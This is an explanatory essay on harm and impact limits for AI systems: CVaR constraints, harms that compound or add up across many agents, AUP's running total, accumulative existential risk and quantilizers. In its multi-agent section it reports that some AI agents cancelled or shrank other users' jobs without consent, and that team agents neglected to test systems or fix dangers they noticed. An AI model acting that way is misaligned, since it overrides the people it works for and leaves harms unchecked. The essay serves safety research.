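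Tetteh and Fleming argue that an algorithm can control the tail when it can reliably produce runs that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, every test run of OQ-SAC was safe, with a median reward of 2,931. On PointGoal2, safe runs earned almost no reward. On PointButton1, some safe runs earned a high reward, but only 7% of runs were safe. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot needs to go. A runner that is too fast can slow down a little and still make progress, but a robot surrounded by hazards may have no similar adjustment to make.

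The explanation fits all eight tasks, but so would any other difference between locomotion and navigation. To separate the explanation from these alternatives, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27 while the worst-10% cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen, the reward fell to 6.8 and the cost reached 397. The version with two hazards did not fit the pattern, because its policy earned no reward. No version was safe, and each was trained only once, so the trend is suggestive at best.

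Better training might also succeed where these methods failed. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, applied CVaR limits to individual steps and not to the total cost of a run. They trained for 5 to 10 million steps, compared with 1 million in most of Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, and recorded zero cost in four navigation tasks:

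| Task | Cost, no limit | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, no limit | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The limit reduced the reward by 38% on Goal and 89% on Button, but the robot did better with it on Push. These figures are averages over only the last ten runs. If a policy broke the rules in a tenth of its runs, there would still be about a 35% chance of seeing no violations in ten runs. If all four tasks' policies broke the rules that often, the chance of seeing no violations on any task would be only 1.5%, so at least some of them were probably safer than that. The results are a good reason not to assume that the failures Tetteh and Fleming reported apply to navigation in general.

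### Damage that keeps growing

In all these examples, harm has a fixed size once it occurs. But a fire spreads, a failed power line overloads nearby lines, and a run on one bank can start runs on others. Suppose each unit of damage causes m further units on average. An initial harm of h then grows to h + mh + m²h + …, which equals h/(1 − m) if m is less than 1.

If the harm figures for the original plans are only the initial damage, C's 95 units grow past 100 once m exceeds 0.05. B's 30 units pass 100 only if m exceeds 0.7, and A's 5 units only if it exceeds 0.95. If m were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of a catastrophe would be 95% for C, 30% for B and 5% for A. Large initial damage can also raise m. A city with ten fire crews can contain five fires much more easily than thirty, and the fires that nobody attends spread faster.

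A defender of the limit can object that harm should mean total harm, including whatever follows from the act. C's 95 units would then already include all the growth, and C would still be below the line. This is correct, but applying the measure then requires predicting how far the damage will spread. A measure that stops counting after a fixed period, as attainable utility preservation does, could record 95 units and leave out the damage that comes later.

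A small start isn't always safe either. If each case of a disease causes two more on average, a single case has about an 80% chance of starting an epidemic in the simplest model. Keeping the initial damage small helps most when damage shrinks from one round to the next, or when people can contain a small event but not a large one.

The robot experiments offer only a hint about this. Tetteh and Fleming plotted 40 test runs for each task, and in the worst navigation runs, violations built up over much of the run. An operator watching would have had time to stop such a run. But a violation in these tasks doesn't cause further violations the way a fire spreads, so the plots can't show whether near-limit damage tends to escalate.

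### Restoring the guarantee with a limit on the tail

A plan can't cause a catastrophe if none of its possible outcomes does more than 100 units of harm. Limiting the worst cases in this way makes it true again that harm under the limit is "by construction" not catastrophic, but it is practical only where something restricts what can happen and people can check that restriction. Elsewhere, a system that had to rule out any chance of catastrophe could do almost nothing, since even sending out a lorry has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) combines a CVaR limit during training with a check of the finished policy. This approach suits a robot in a small, well-understood space better than a system that acts in the wider economy.

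In most other settings, designers would have to use a limit like CVaR and accept a small chance of catastrophe. If R is no higher than the line, this chance is below α. That may be good enough, but the limit still permits enormous catastrophes if they are rare enough. For example, a limit of 100 on the average harm in the worst 10% of cases permits a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million units of harm, with no harm otherwise, because 10,000,000 × 0.000001/0.1 = 100.

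John Armstrong and Damiano Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, prove that in many standard market models some optimisers can do as well with a CVaR limit as without one. One example is a trader who benefits from gains but cares less and less about each further loss, perhaps because the worst that can happen to them is losing their job. This trader can sell insurance against a very rare disaster. Making the disaster ten times rarer and the loss ten times larger leaves the CVaR roughly the same, but buyers in these models pay more per unit of expected loss as the insured event becomes rarer and worse. The trader can therefore collect more in premiums while staying within the limit.

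An AI system whose objective leaves out harm is as indifferent to large losses as this trader. But the theorem also requires a market that pays ever more for taking on rarer disasters, and it is much less clear that an AI system's plans would offer anything similar. *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019) extends the analysis towards a wider family of risk measures and takes a risk-neutral trader with limited liability as the worst case. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) proposes applying the limits dynamically instead of once to the final result. Armstrong and Brigo's own remedy is a limit that counts each further unit of loss more heavily than the one before, which restrains the trader in reasonable markets. Squaring the harm is a simple way to do this. A cap of 10,000 on the average of H² still permits C and G but rejects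 E, F and the one-in-a-million disaster.

All these limits require designers to know how likely rare events are and how much harm they do. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that estimates become noisier as the limit covers rarer cases. By their analysis, estimating the average of the worst 0.1% as precisely as that of the worst 10% takes about a hundred times as many runs. Their method, Canary, avoids this by using only the mean and standard deviation of the cost, which every run helps to estimate. By Cantelli's inequality, the chance that the cost is at least λ above its mean is no more than σ²/(σ² + λ²), whatever the distribution. To guarantee at most a 2% chance of exceeding the limit, the mean has to be seven standard deviations below it, and a guarantee of one in a million requires a thousand standard deviations.

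They tested several methods with a 2% limit on the chance of exceeding a cost threshold. Each cell gives the share of runs that exceeded the threshold, then the reward:

| Task | No limit | Probability limit | CVaR limit | Canary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 69.4%; 1,321 | 3.0%; 203 | 3.8%; 123 | 0.2%; 81 |
| PointGoal | 51.2%; 69.0 | 6.0%; 12.1 | 1.5%; 6.4 | 1.1%; 4.0 |
| IcyLake | 30.8%; 1.00 | 4.1%; 0.96 | 2.0%; 0.93 | 1.6%; 0.67 |

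A policy that meets a CVaR limit on the worst 2% also meets the 2% probability limit. The method with a CVaR limit exceeded the threshold in 3.8% of EcoAnt runs, so it must have failed to meet its own limit. Canary was safe on average in all three tasks, but on two of them it earned only about 6% of the reward available with no limit. Assuming a normal distribution with the mean and spread of Canary's costs on EcoAnt would have underestimated the frequency of violations by a factor of about two million.

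Designers can also extrapolate from milder losses. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, take all the losses above a moderate threshold u and fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the amounts by which they exceed it. The curve has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If p is the chance of exceeding u, the estimated average of the worst share α is

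CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [1 + ((p/α)^ξ − 1)/ξ]

Policies trained this way to hedge financial risks lost less in extreme scenarios than those trained on the observed tail alone, and behaved similarly in ordinary conditions. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of curve for robots in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, because they found that a normal curve did not capture the tail.

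The answer depends heavily on the shape, though. Suppose 5% of a system's runs do more than 20 units of harm, the scale is 10, and the designers want the average of the worst 0.1%:

| Shape ξ | Estimated average of the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84 |
| 0.3 | 141 |
| 0.5 | 283 |
| 0.9 | 3,766 |
| 1 or more | Infinite |

With a limit of 100, a system with a shape of 0.1 would pass and one with a shape of 0.3 would fail. A thousand test runs would provide about 50 losses above the threshold. The usual estimate of the shape would then have a standard error of about 0.16, which is too large for the designers to reliably tell the two systems apart. Extrapolation also assumes that extreme losses follow the same pattern as milder ones, but data from a thousand fires that crews put out in time may be little help in predicting one that spreads faster than they can respond.

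## Many permitted harms added together

Plan C from the four-plan example always does 95 units of harm, so limits on the mean, the probability and the tail all permit it. But if two systems carry out plan C in the same city and the damage adds up, the city suffers 190 units, above a catastrophe line of 100. To rule out catastrophe, a limit has to cover the combined harm from everything that contributes to it.

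### Per action, per task, per system and in total

Designers could apply a limit of 100 at any of four levels. Each of the first three examples in the table stays within its own limit but would break the limit in the next row.

| The limit of 100 applies to | What it permits | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Each action | One task made up of 20 actions that do 30 units each | 600 |
| Each task | One system that completes ten tasks and does 60 units in each | 600 |
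| Each system over its lifetime | 1,000 systems that do 95 units each | 95,000 |
| All systems together | Any number of systems, as long as their combined harm is no more than 100 | 100 |

A system that maximises output has a reason to exploit a limit on single actions. Such a limit forbids plan D, which does 400 units of harm, but permits five actions of 80 units each that together do the same thing.

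A limit on each system can fail even if nobody exploits it. All thousand operators can prove that their system complied, and the total harm is still 950 times the catastrophe line. Simple addition may exaggerate how bad this is. People could probably recover from a thousand warehouse fires spread across different countries over fifty years, but the same fires in one country in one week might overwhelm it. A limit on the total also needs a time period, since a cap of 100 units a year permits 5,000 over fifty years.

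### A 1% chance taken a hundred times

Small chances of catastrophe also add up over many acts. Plan G, which passed all three limits in the previous example, has a 1% chance of doing 500 units of harm. If a system carries out G 100 times and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep the total chance over 100 acts to 1%, designers would have to limit the chance per act to about 1 in 10,000. For a million acts, they would have to limit it to about 1 in 100 million.

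The outcomes may not be independent, especially if the acts come from copies of one model. In the extreme case, a hidden flaw means that either all hundred acts fail or none do. The chance of any catastrophe is then only 1%, but if it happens, there are a hundred catastrophes at once, which do 50,000 units of harm. The average number of catastrophes is one whether or not the outcomes are independent.

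*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which this kind of dependence mattered. Nine agents each chose one of two services or waited, and the group completed all eight available jobs if at least six agents chose the first service and at least two chose the second. The researchers gave agents in some groups one shared number and agents in other groups different numbers. In two of the models, individual agents chose each service at nearly the same rate under both arrangements, but the group results differed markedly, which testing agents one at a time would not have revealed.

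### One agent's running total

Turner's 2018 proposal deals with splitting and repetition inside a single agent by keeping a running total. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the agent in effect maximises

u − (sum of its penalties)/(N × unit)

Here u is between 0 and 1, the unit is at most the impact of making one paperclip, and N is the number of units the designers allow. If a plan's penalties total more than N units, its score is below zero, and the agent does better by doing nothing.

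The agent calculates a separate penalty for each step. If it plans to open a door, cross the room and sit down, it first compares waiting the whole time with opening the door and then waiting. It then compares only opening the door with also crossing the room, and so on. Both gains and losses in what the agent could achieve add to the total penalty.

Penalties under Turner's measure, AUP, are never negative, so Turner can prove that no later action reduces the total. Under some other measures, an agent rewarded for saving a vase might smash it afterwards to bring the world closer to how it would have been without the agent. Under AUP, smashing the vase would add a second penalty to the first.

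Splitting an action into steps doesn't reduce the total either. Suppose an action lowers the agent's prospects for some goal by 4 points. If the agent takes two steps that lower them by 1 and 3, the total is still 4. If the first step lowers them by 10 and the second raises them by 6, the total is 16, because increases count too. Building a second, more powerful agent to do the work shouldn't help, since Turner argues that this counts about as much as being that agent. Turner lists one tactic that the running total doesn't stop, which is preparing in advance so that a later step registers less impact. Turner suggests penalising steps that don't advance the agent's goal, but leaves the details open.

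However, the running total covers only one agent's actions. Each agent compares its next action with doing nothing in a world that already includes the effects of other agents' actions. A thousand agents with a budget of a thousand units each can therefore use a million units in total. Turner expects AUP agents not to cooperate on anything that increases their impact, because each would incur a penalty for the result, but harms can add up without cooperation.

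### Gradual drift and the sum of many budgets

In the 2018 discussion about what impact measures should achieve, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that things could go wrong gradually. In the bad outcome he considered most likely, AI makes the world change faster and faster, people understand less of what is happening, and they have to rely on AI to get anything done. The world would then drift into disaster over months or years, without any AI having a large impact that its designers had meant to prevent. In that situation, people would want AI systems that help them negotiate agreements or improve their institutions. Such systems would be useful because they changed a lot, and Christiano asked what "low impact" would mean for them.

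Turner replied that a limit would stop each agent from pushing the world far in any direction. A good measure would also keep the joint impact of many agents within the sum of their individual budgets. Turner thought this would help slow the drift, but did not claim it would prevent it.

Whether joint harm stays within that sum depends on what the agents know about each other. Suppose a hospital has mains power and a backup generator. One system diverts the mains supply for an hour, and another takes the generator apart for maintenance. Either act alone does 1 unit of harm, but together they cut off the hospital's power and do 200. If the second system acts later and knows that the mains supply is off, it predicts 199 units of added harm, so a limit of 100 stops it.

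More generally, if agents act in turn and each correctly predicts how much harm it adds to what came before, the additions sum to the joint harm, which then can't exceed the sum of the budgets. But if the two systems at the hospital act at the same moment and each assumes the other is idle, each predicts 1 unit of harm and the joint harm is 200.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose using this effect on purpose. In their example, people need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one. Each assesses its own impact as if the other were switched off, and judges it to be low because one coordinate isn't enough to hit the asteroid. With both coordinates, people can deflect it. Two outputs that each seem low-impact could combine to cause harm in the same way.

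They also warn that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, but they call this a patch and say it doesn't prove that no other problems exist. The laser scheme depends on the same kind of indifference, so indifference alone can't guarantee that low impacts stay low when they combine.

Even if joint harm never exceeds the sum of the budgets, n agents with a budget of R each can together do up to n × R of harm, which grows without limit as n does. Software is easy to copy, and no designer controls how many agents other people run. If each agent may do 0.1 units of harm, a thousand of them can do at most 100, but ten thousand can do 1,000. Designers could keep the total under 100 for any number of agents by allowing the first agent 50 units, the second 25, and each later one half as much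 as the one before. The tenth would then get about 0.1 units and the twentieth about 0.0001.

A shared budget would be better if somebody could enforce it. It would also weaken the incentive to run up to the limit, because harm done by one system would leave less allowance for the others. With 100 units to share, an operator could run plan C once for an output of 90, plan B three times for 210, or plan A twenty times for 800. Plan A, the least harmful per run, produces by far the most, provided there are twenty separate jobs to do and their outputs add up. But someone would have to count every system and stop new ones from starting once the budget was used up, and no company can do that to its competitors.

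### Damage that makes a catastrophe more likely

Separate harms can also help cause a catastrophe even if their total stays below the line, much as the early damage from a single event can make the rest harder to contain. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system turning everything into paperclips. On the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

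Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. By then AI has spread convincing fakes, opened security holes in household devices, extended surveillance, eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 and eroded basic rights. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

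None of the earlier disruptions would count as a catastrophe by itself, so a limit that forbids only catastrophes could permit them all. But the scenario is a thought experiment that describes how a collapse might happen, not how likely it is, and Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds are.

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, described a related idea to the interviewer Andy Fitch: some problems are risk factors, which may not threaten humanity's future themselves but make other threats more dangerous. He estimated that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century. He considers climate change more important as a risk factor than as a direct threat. He also mentioned mass unemployment caused by AI, which could lead distressed countries to adopt radical policies.

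Kasirzadeh treats accumulated damage as part of the collapse itself, whereas Ord's risk factors make some other catastrophe more likely. She quotes Ord as an example of the decisive view, because he defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Either way, people who care only about catastrophe have a reason to care about some harms below the line. Suppose a harm of 95 units raises the chance of a million-unit catastrophe by one in 10,000. That increase adds 100 units of expected harm, which is more than the direct harm. Nobody has measured such effects, and they surely vary a lot. A loss of trust in elections might raise the chance of catastrophe considerably more than a warehouse fire, which probably has almost no effect on it.

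### Recovery between harms

A defender of the limit can reply that societies repair damage between shocks and may even learn to cope better. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, found evidence of this in the distant past. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord says that humanity may have survived 2,000 centuries of natural risks partly because it is resilient, which would be mildly reassuring about risks that people create. But he adds that the natural shocks may have been rare.

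Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, in which an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Her accumulative hypothesis allows for local recoveries, as long as the whole system becomes more fragile over time.

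The disagreement is partly about whether damage slows repair. Suppose AI systems do a fixed amount of new harm every year, and people repair half of the outstanding damage each year. The damage then levels off at twice the yearly harm. Suppose instead that the share people repair falls as damage grows, from 50% when there is almost none to 25% at 100 units and zero at 200. Then they can never repair more than 25 units in a year.

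| New harm each year | Damage if people always repair half | Damage if repair slows as damage grows |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Settles at 48 | Settles at 80 |
| 26 | Settles at 52 | Never settles, and passes 100 in year 26 |

Two more units of harm a year hardly matter if people always repair half the damage, but they turn a stable situation into a collapse if repair slows. The collapse would also be hard to see coming. Damage rises by only about one unit a year in the ten years before it passes 100, so observers might reasonably think the worst was over, but it accelerates after that.

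Visible harm can also prompt people to change the rules. Ord told Fitch that humanity is good at learning by trial and error, because after a failure people can see what went wrong and want to fix it. People can learn this way from harm below the line, but not from an existential catastrophe. The cause is harder to identify, though, when a thousand systems each do a little damage to the same institution. Kasirzadeh suggests having separate bodies monitor different sectors and share their data, as financial regulators do to track risks to the whole banking system.

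### Experiments with groups of agents

Two studies from 2026 compare groups of AI agents with single agents. Both provide evidence about whether reasonable behaviour by each agent produces a good result overall, though neither tests impact limits.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated four settings in which several users compete for a shared resource. They compared one agent that served all the users with a team in which every user had a separate agent and the agents could send each other messages. For Claude Opus 5, the scores in three of the settings were:

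| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged code, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

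In the fourth setting, where groups ordered food or booked trips, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. On the teams, the agent that placed the order often did so before reading the message containing the request.

The computing budget is the closest of these to a shared limit on harm, because it was a fixed total that couldn't cover everyone's needs. The teams mostly wasted it, because in larger teams many agents never acted and others spent tokens on work they didn't finish. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent.

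Adding a lead agent to direct the others raised the Claude teams' scores at every team size. Teams of four and eight did better than the single agent once their lead had instructions to rank jobs by value. A shared budget for harm would probably also need someone to allocate it. However, the losses in these settings were mainly unfinished work and missed appointments, so they are weak evidence that larger groups do more damage. Some losses were also avoidable, since clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score in the clinic to 95.3%, well above the single agent's.

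*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that shared a goal. In one task, agents had to write software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal in the task if missed. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. In some runs a single agent wrote the software, and in others a manager and eight programmers wrote it, all running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and between 1 and 5 points for the two least capable ones.

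The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and were less likely than single agents to test the finished system or to fix a danger they found. Across the five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage, which shrank to 4 points once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker in a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. There, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

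Group chats and mutual review did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any part of it. If a thousand systems each had their own impact limit, nobody would be responsible for the whole unless people created that role.

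## How low the limit can go before it stops useful work

Lowering the limit helps with most of the problems discussed so far, but it also rules out more plans, including some useful ones. The case for accepting harm below a conservative limit therefore depends on its last premise, that plans below the limit can still do enough useful work.

### What each cut costs

In the four-plan example, lowering the limit from 100 to 50 makes the system switch from plan C to plan B. Output falls by 20 units and harm by 65. Output and harm are measured in different units, so the larger drop in harm doesn't by itself make this a good trade.

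| Limit lowered | Change of plan | Output lost | Harm avoided | Worth it if a unit of harm matters more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 100 to 50 | C to B | 20 | 65 | 0.31 units of output |
| From 50 to 10 | B to A | 30 | 25 | 1.2 units of output |
| From 10 to 0 | A to nothing | 40 | 5 | 8 units of output |

Each cut to the limit sacrifices more output per unit of harm avoided than the one before. TurnTrout proves that this is always true of the plans a scaled penalty selects. As R rises, each new plan adds less score per unit of impact than the last. The first cuts to a high limit therefore tend to sacrifice the least output per unit of harm avoided, which is a good argument for some caution.

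A hard limit can still allow a very bad trade of extra harm for extra output. Suppose another plan had an output of 72 and a harm of 60. With a limit from 60 to 94, the system would choose this plan over B, doing twice the harm for two more units of output. Under a scaled penalty, no value of R would make this plan the best one.

A low limit also hurts performance much more in some tasks than in others. In most of the linear programs, a small margin worsened the solution by 1% or less, while some simulated robots lost nearly all their reward under tighter constraints.

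To choose between C and B, designers only need to know whether a unit of harm is worth more or less than 0.31 units of output, which is often obvious once they know what the harm is. But a value-agnostic measure can give the same reading for a broken leg as for a commuter's delay, and then nobody can tell from the reading whether a cut is worth making.

### Neutral, safe and useful at once

In 2019 Rohin Shah restated his doubt about impact measures as a conflict between three aims: objectivity (being value-agnostic), safety (preventing every catastrophe) and usefulness. Achieving any two is much easier than achieving all three. A system that does nothing is objective and safe but not useful. An unrestricted maximiser is objective and may be very useful, until it causes a catastrophe. A system that fully understood what people want could be safe and useful, but it would not be objective.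 Shah thought researchers had aimed for objectivity and safety and said little about usefulness, and he expected the conflict to be severe.

Krakovna told AXRP that she largely agreed. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives an example in which no setting of the limit helps. An AI system runs a chemical plant and can choose among several reactions with different waste products. The designers penalise the total mass of waste because they don't know which products are dangerous. The system then looks for a reaction that makes a lot of product and little waste, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would give off only oxygen.

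Suppose two reactions are equally productive, one releasing 10 tonnes of poison and the other 50 tonnes of oxygen. With a limit of 100 tonnes, the system chooses the poison, because it breaks ties in favor of the plan with less impact. With a limit of 20, the poison is the only reaction allowed. With a limit of 5, neither is allowed and the plant closes. Lowering the limit excludes the harmless reaction first, and no limit makes the system choose it.

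A low limit can also be dangerous when doing nothing is dangerous. Impact measures usually compare a plan with inaction, but for a system driving a car on a motorway, inaction means a crash. Steering normally changes that outcome a great deal, so a strict enough limit would forbid it. Lindner and colleagues say that designers need a different safe baseline for such tasks, and that finding one is an open problem. They also point out that a limit on all change discourages good side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no extra cost.

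The conflict gets worse as systems become more capable. In a chaotic environment, even ordinary movements eventually change the weather. A system that can't predict these changes counts no impact, but one with a powerful physics engine might count a great deal and so have a reason to stay still. A limit that suits one model could therefore stop its more capable successor from doing the same job. If the designers raise the limit so the successor can work, they also allow real damage, because the measure doesn't distinguish a hurricane from a harmless change in the wind.

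One remedy is to measure only the changes that matter, but somebody has to decide which those are. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the measure counts displaced mass, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison. Such a value-agnostic measure goes wrong because it leaves out how much more people care about human lives than about orbits.

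Krakovna does not think it is very important for a measure to be value-agnostic. Designers could put preferences into the way the measure represents the world, or give more weight to the options people care about. She isn't certain this would be easier than teaching a system human values in general, but an objective with a separate part for low impact might be easier for people to inspect.

Naiff and Goel offer reasons to think learning what counts as impact is the easier problem. A measure can overstate impact and still be safe, although the system then does less. People also agree more about which changes are large than about which are good. Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would have agreed that invading Poland was momentous. Designers could therefore count an act as high-impact if anyone would consider it so.

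If Naiff and Goel are right, designers could identify drastic acts without settling what is good. That would help them avoid catastrophes, but it would help much less with the choice between B and C. To choose between them, designers need to know how much output would justify 65 units of harm, and people who agree that a change is large may disagree completely about that.

### A high limit or a low one

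A rule that forbids only catastrophe is fairly simple, but it permits serious damage such as plan C's. If designers set the limit low enough to exclude serious damage, it also restricts ordinary effects like noise, waste and lost business, and they have to decide which of these effects people would accept. The rule then loses much of the simplicity that made a limit on catastrophe attractive.

Turner expects catastrophes to require far more power than useful plans do. If he is right, designers can set a limit well below any catastrophe and still get useful work done. In the example, any limit from 30 to 94 gives them B.

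The gap in power is a good reply to the fear that a safe limit would rule out all useful work. It helps less with serious harm below the catastrophe line, because a plan can do harm without gaining power. For example, a system might run a plant that poisons a river and end up about as powerful as before, so a low limit on power gained would permit the poisoning.

The gap also depends on the task. Naiff and Goel cite a test proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. This would require technology far beyond anything people have, but the intended effect is small. So an extremely capable system can still do useful work under a low limit. Replacing a country's power stations, however, is meant to make a large change. For jobs like that, the limit has to be high, and the useful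 plans may have as much impact as some catastrophes.

Even if a safe and useful range exists, designers may not recognise it. Naiff and Goel warn that as designers gradually relax a penalty, some of the resulting harms may appear only years later, and that the system may foresee them when its designers don't. The designers could then leave the safe range without realising it.

If designers know how much output they need, they can avoid some of the dilemma by requiring the system to reach that output with as little harm as possible. For an output of 70 it chooses B, even if the limit is 100, and nobody has to say what a unit of harm is worth. The hard limit is still necessary, because without it a target of 91 would make the system choose D. The method suits a job with a natural end, such as repairing a bridge, better than a business that always wants to sell more.

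### Putting a price on harm

A scaled penalty, u − I/R, reduces the pull towards the limit more directly. It charges the system 1/R units of output for each unit of harm. With output in its original units, the system chooses as follows (with scores between 0 and 1, the values of R would be 100 times larger):

| R | Price of a unit of harm (1/R) | Plan chosen | Output | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
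| Below 0.125 | More than 8 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 to 0.83 | 1.2 to 8 | A | 40 | 5 |
| 0.83 to 3.25 | 0.31 to 1.2 | B | 70 | 30 |
| 3.25 to 30.5 | 0.033 to 0.31 | C | 90 | 95 |
| Above 30.5 | Less than 0.033 | D | 100 | 400 |

If a unit of harm is as bad as losing half a unit of output, a penalty of 0.5 per unit of harm makes the system choose B, the best plan. At 0.1, it chooses C and does almost as much harm as it could without a catastrophe. At 0.01, it chooses D. The penalty therefore removes the incentive to approach the catastrophe line only if it is roughly the right size, and setting it far too low permits the catastrophe that the scheme was meant to prevent.

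Mistakes of that size are easy to make. A programmer who switches the output units from dollars to cents without adjusting R has in effect multiplied R by 100. A system that would have chosen B at R = 0.9 now chooses D. This mistake doesn't affect a hard limit, because applying the limit doesn't involve comparing output with harm.

It is also unclear how designers should set the weight on impact. Lindner and colleagues quote a suggestion by Turner and his co-authors that the weight expresses how far the designers think their stated objective might be wrong. Doubt about the objective is a good reason for a larger weight, but designers can't work out from it whether the weight should be 0.1 or 0.5, and in the example that difference determines whether the result is C or B.

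Turner replied to Donald Hobson that scores have an upper bound. This excludes plans whose vast output could outweigh any amount of harm, and it also limits how much harm the system can do. Doing nothing has a score of zero and no impact, so the system never chooses a plan whose penalty I/R is greater than its output u. The plan it chooses therefore has an impact of at most R × u. If output can't exceed 100, harm can't exceed 100R.

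At R = 0.9 this ceiling is 90, which is below the catastrophe line, and the system chooses B. As long as the measure is accurate, no plan it chooses can cause a catastrophe, including plans the designers never thought of. At R = 3 the ceiling is 300. The system would still choose B from the original four plans, but if it discovered a plan with an output of 100 and a harm of 110, it would choose that one.

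The guarantee fails if output has no upper bound. Designers can set one by not counting output above 100, but then the system has no reason to produce more, even when it could do so harmlessly.

Combining the penalty with a hard limit of 100 contains the damage from a wrong penalty rate. The system chooses C and not D if designers set the rate far too low, and does less than it could if they set it far too high. The worst result of a wrong rate is therefore the same as under the hard limit alone. To combine the rules, designers need a cautious estimate of where catastrophe begins and a rough idea of what lesser harm is worth. The estimate has to be reliable, but the rate can be quite wrong and still do some good. In the example, any rate from 0.31 to 1.2 gives B, so designers aiming for about 0.6 could miss by a factor of nearly two in either direction.

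### Choosing at random from plans people trust

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as an alternative to maximisers. A quantilizer starts with a range of plans that people trust, such as those that skilled workers have carried out, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the best share q. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the danger of maximisers with an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Human traders could cause a crash too, but they rarely do, so a system that chose at random from their better strategies would probably keep most of that safety.

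The argument has three steps:

1. Let D(a) be the probability of plan a in the trusted range. Picking from the best share q makes a plan at most 1/q times as likely, so its new probability is at most D(a)/q.
2. Multiply each plan's probability by its harm and add up the results. Since harm is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted range.
3. The same reasoning applies to the chance of a catastrophe, which is also at most 1/q times as high as before.

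*Embedded Agency* illustrates this with a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. An apple picked at random is very likely to be fine, even though nobody has inspected it. In a heap of 1,000, the chance of picking the rotten one is 0.1%, or at most 1% if the apple is picked at random from the 100 that look best.

Suppose that operators used to choose plan A 60% of the time, B 30%, C 9.9% and D 0.1%. A quantilizer based on their record would do this:

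| Share q | Chance of D | Average output | Average harm | Upper bound on average harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the operators) | 0.1% | 54 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.4 | 0.25% | 75 | 47 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 90 | 98 | 218 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 91 | 126 | 2,181 |

With q at 0.4, the system is considerably more productive than the operators and usually chooses B. It uses only the operators' record, with no impact measure. Lowering q from 0.4 to 0.1 adds 15 units of output but doubles the average harm and makes the catastrophe four times as likely. At 0.001 the system always chooses D. So designers still have to trade safety against output, now by choosing q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open how to choose the acceptable level of risk and how to estimate the expected error of the trusted range.

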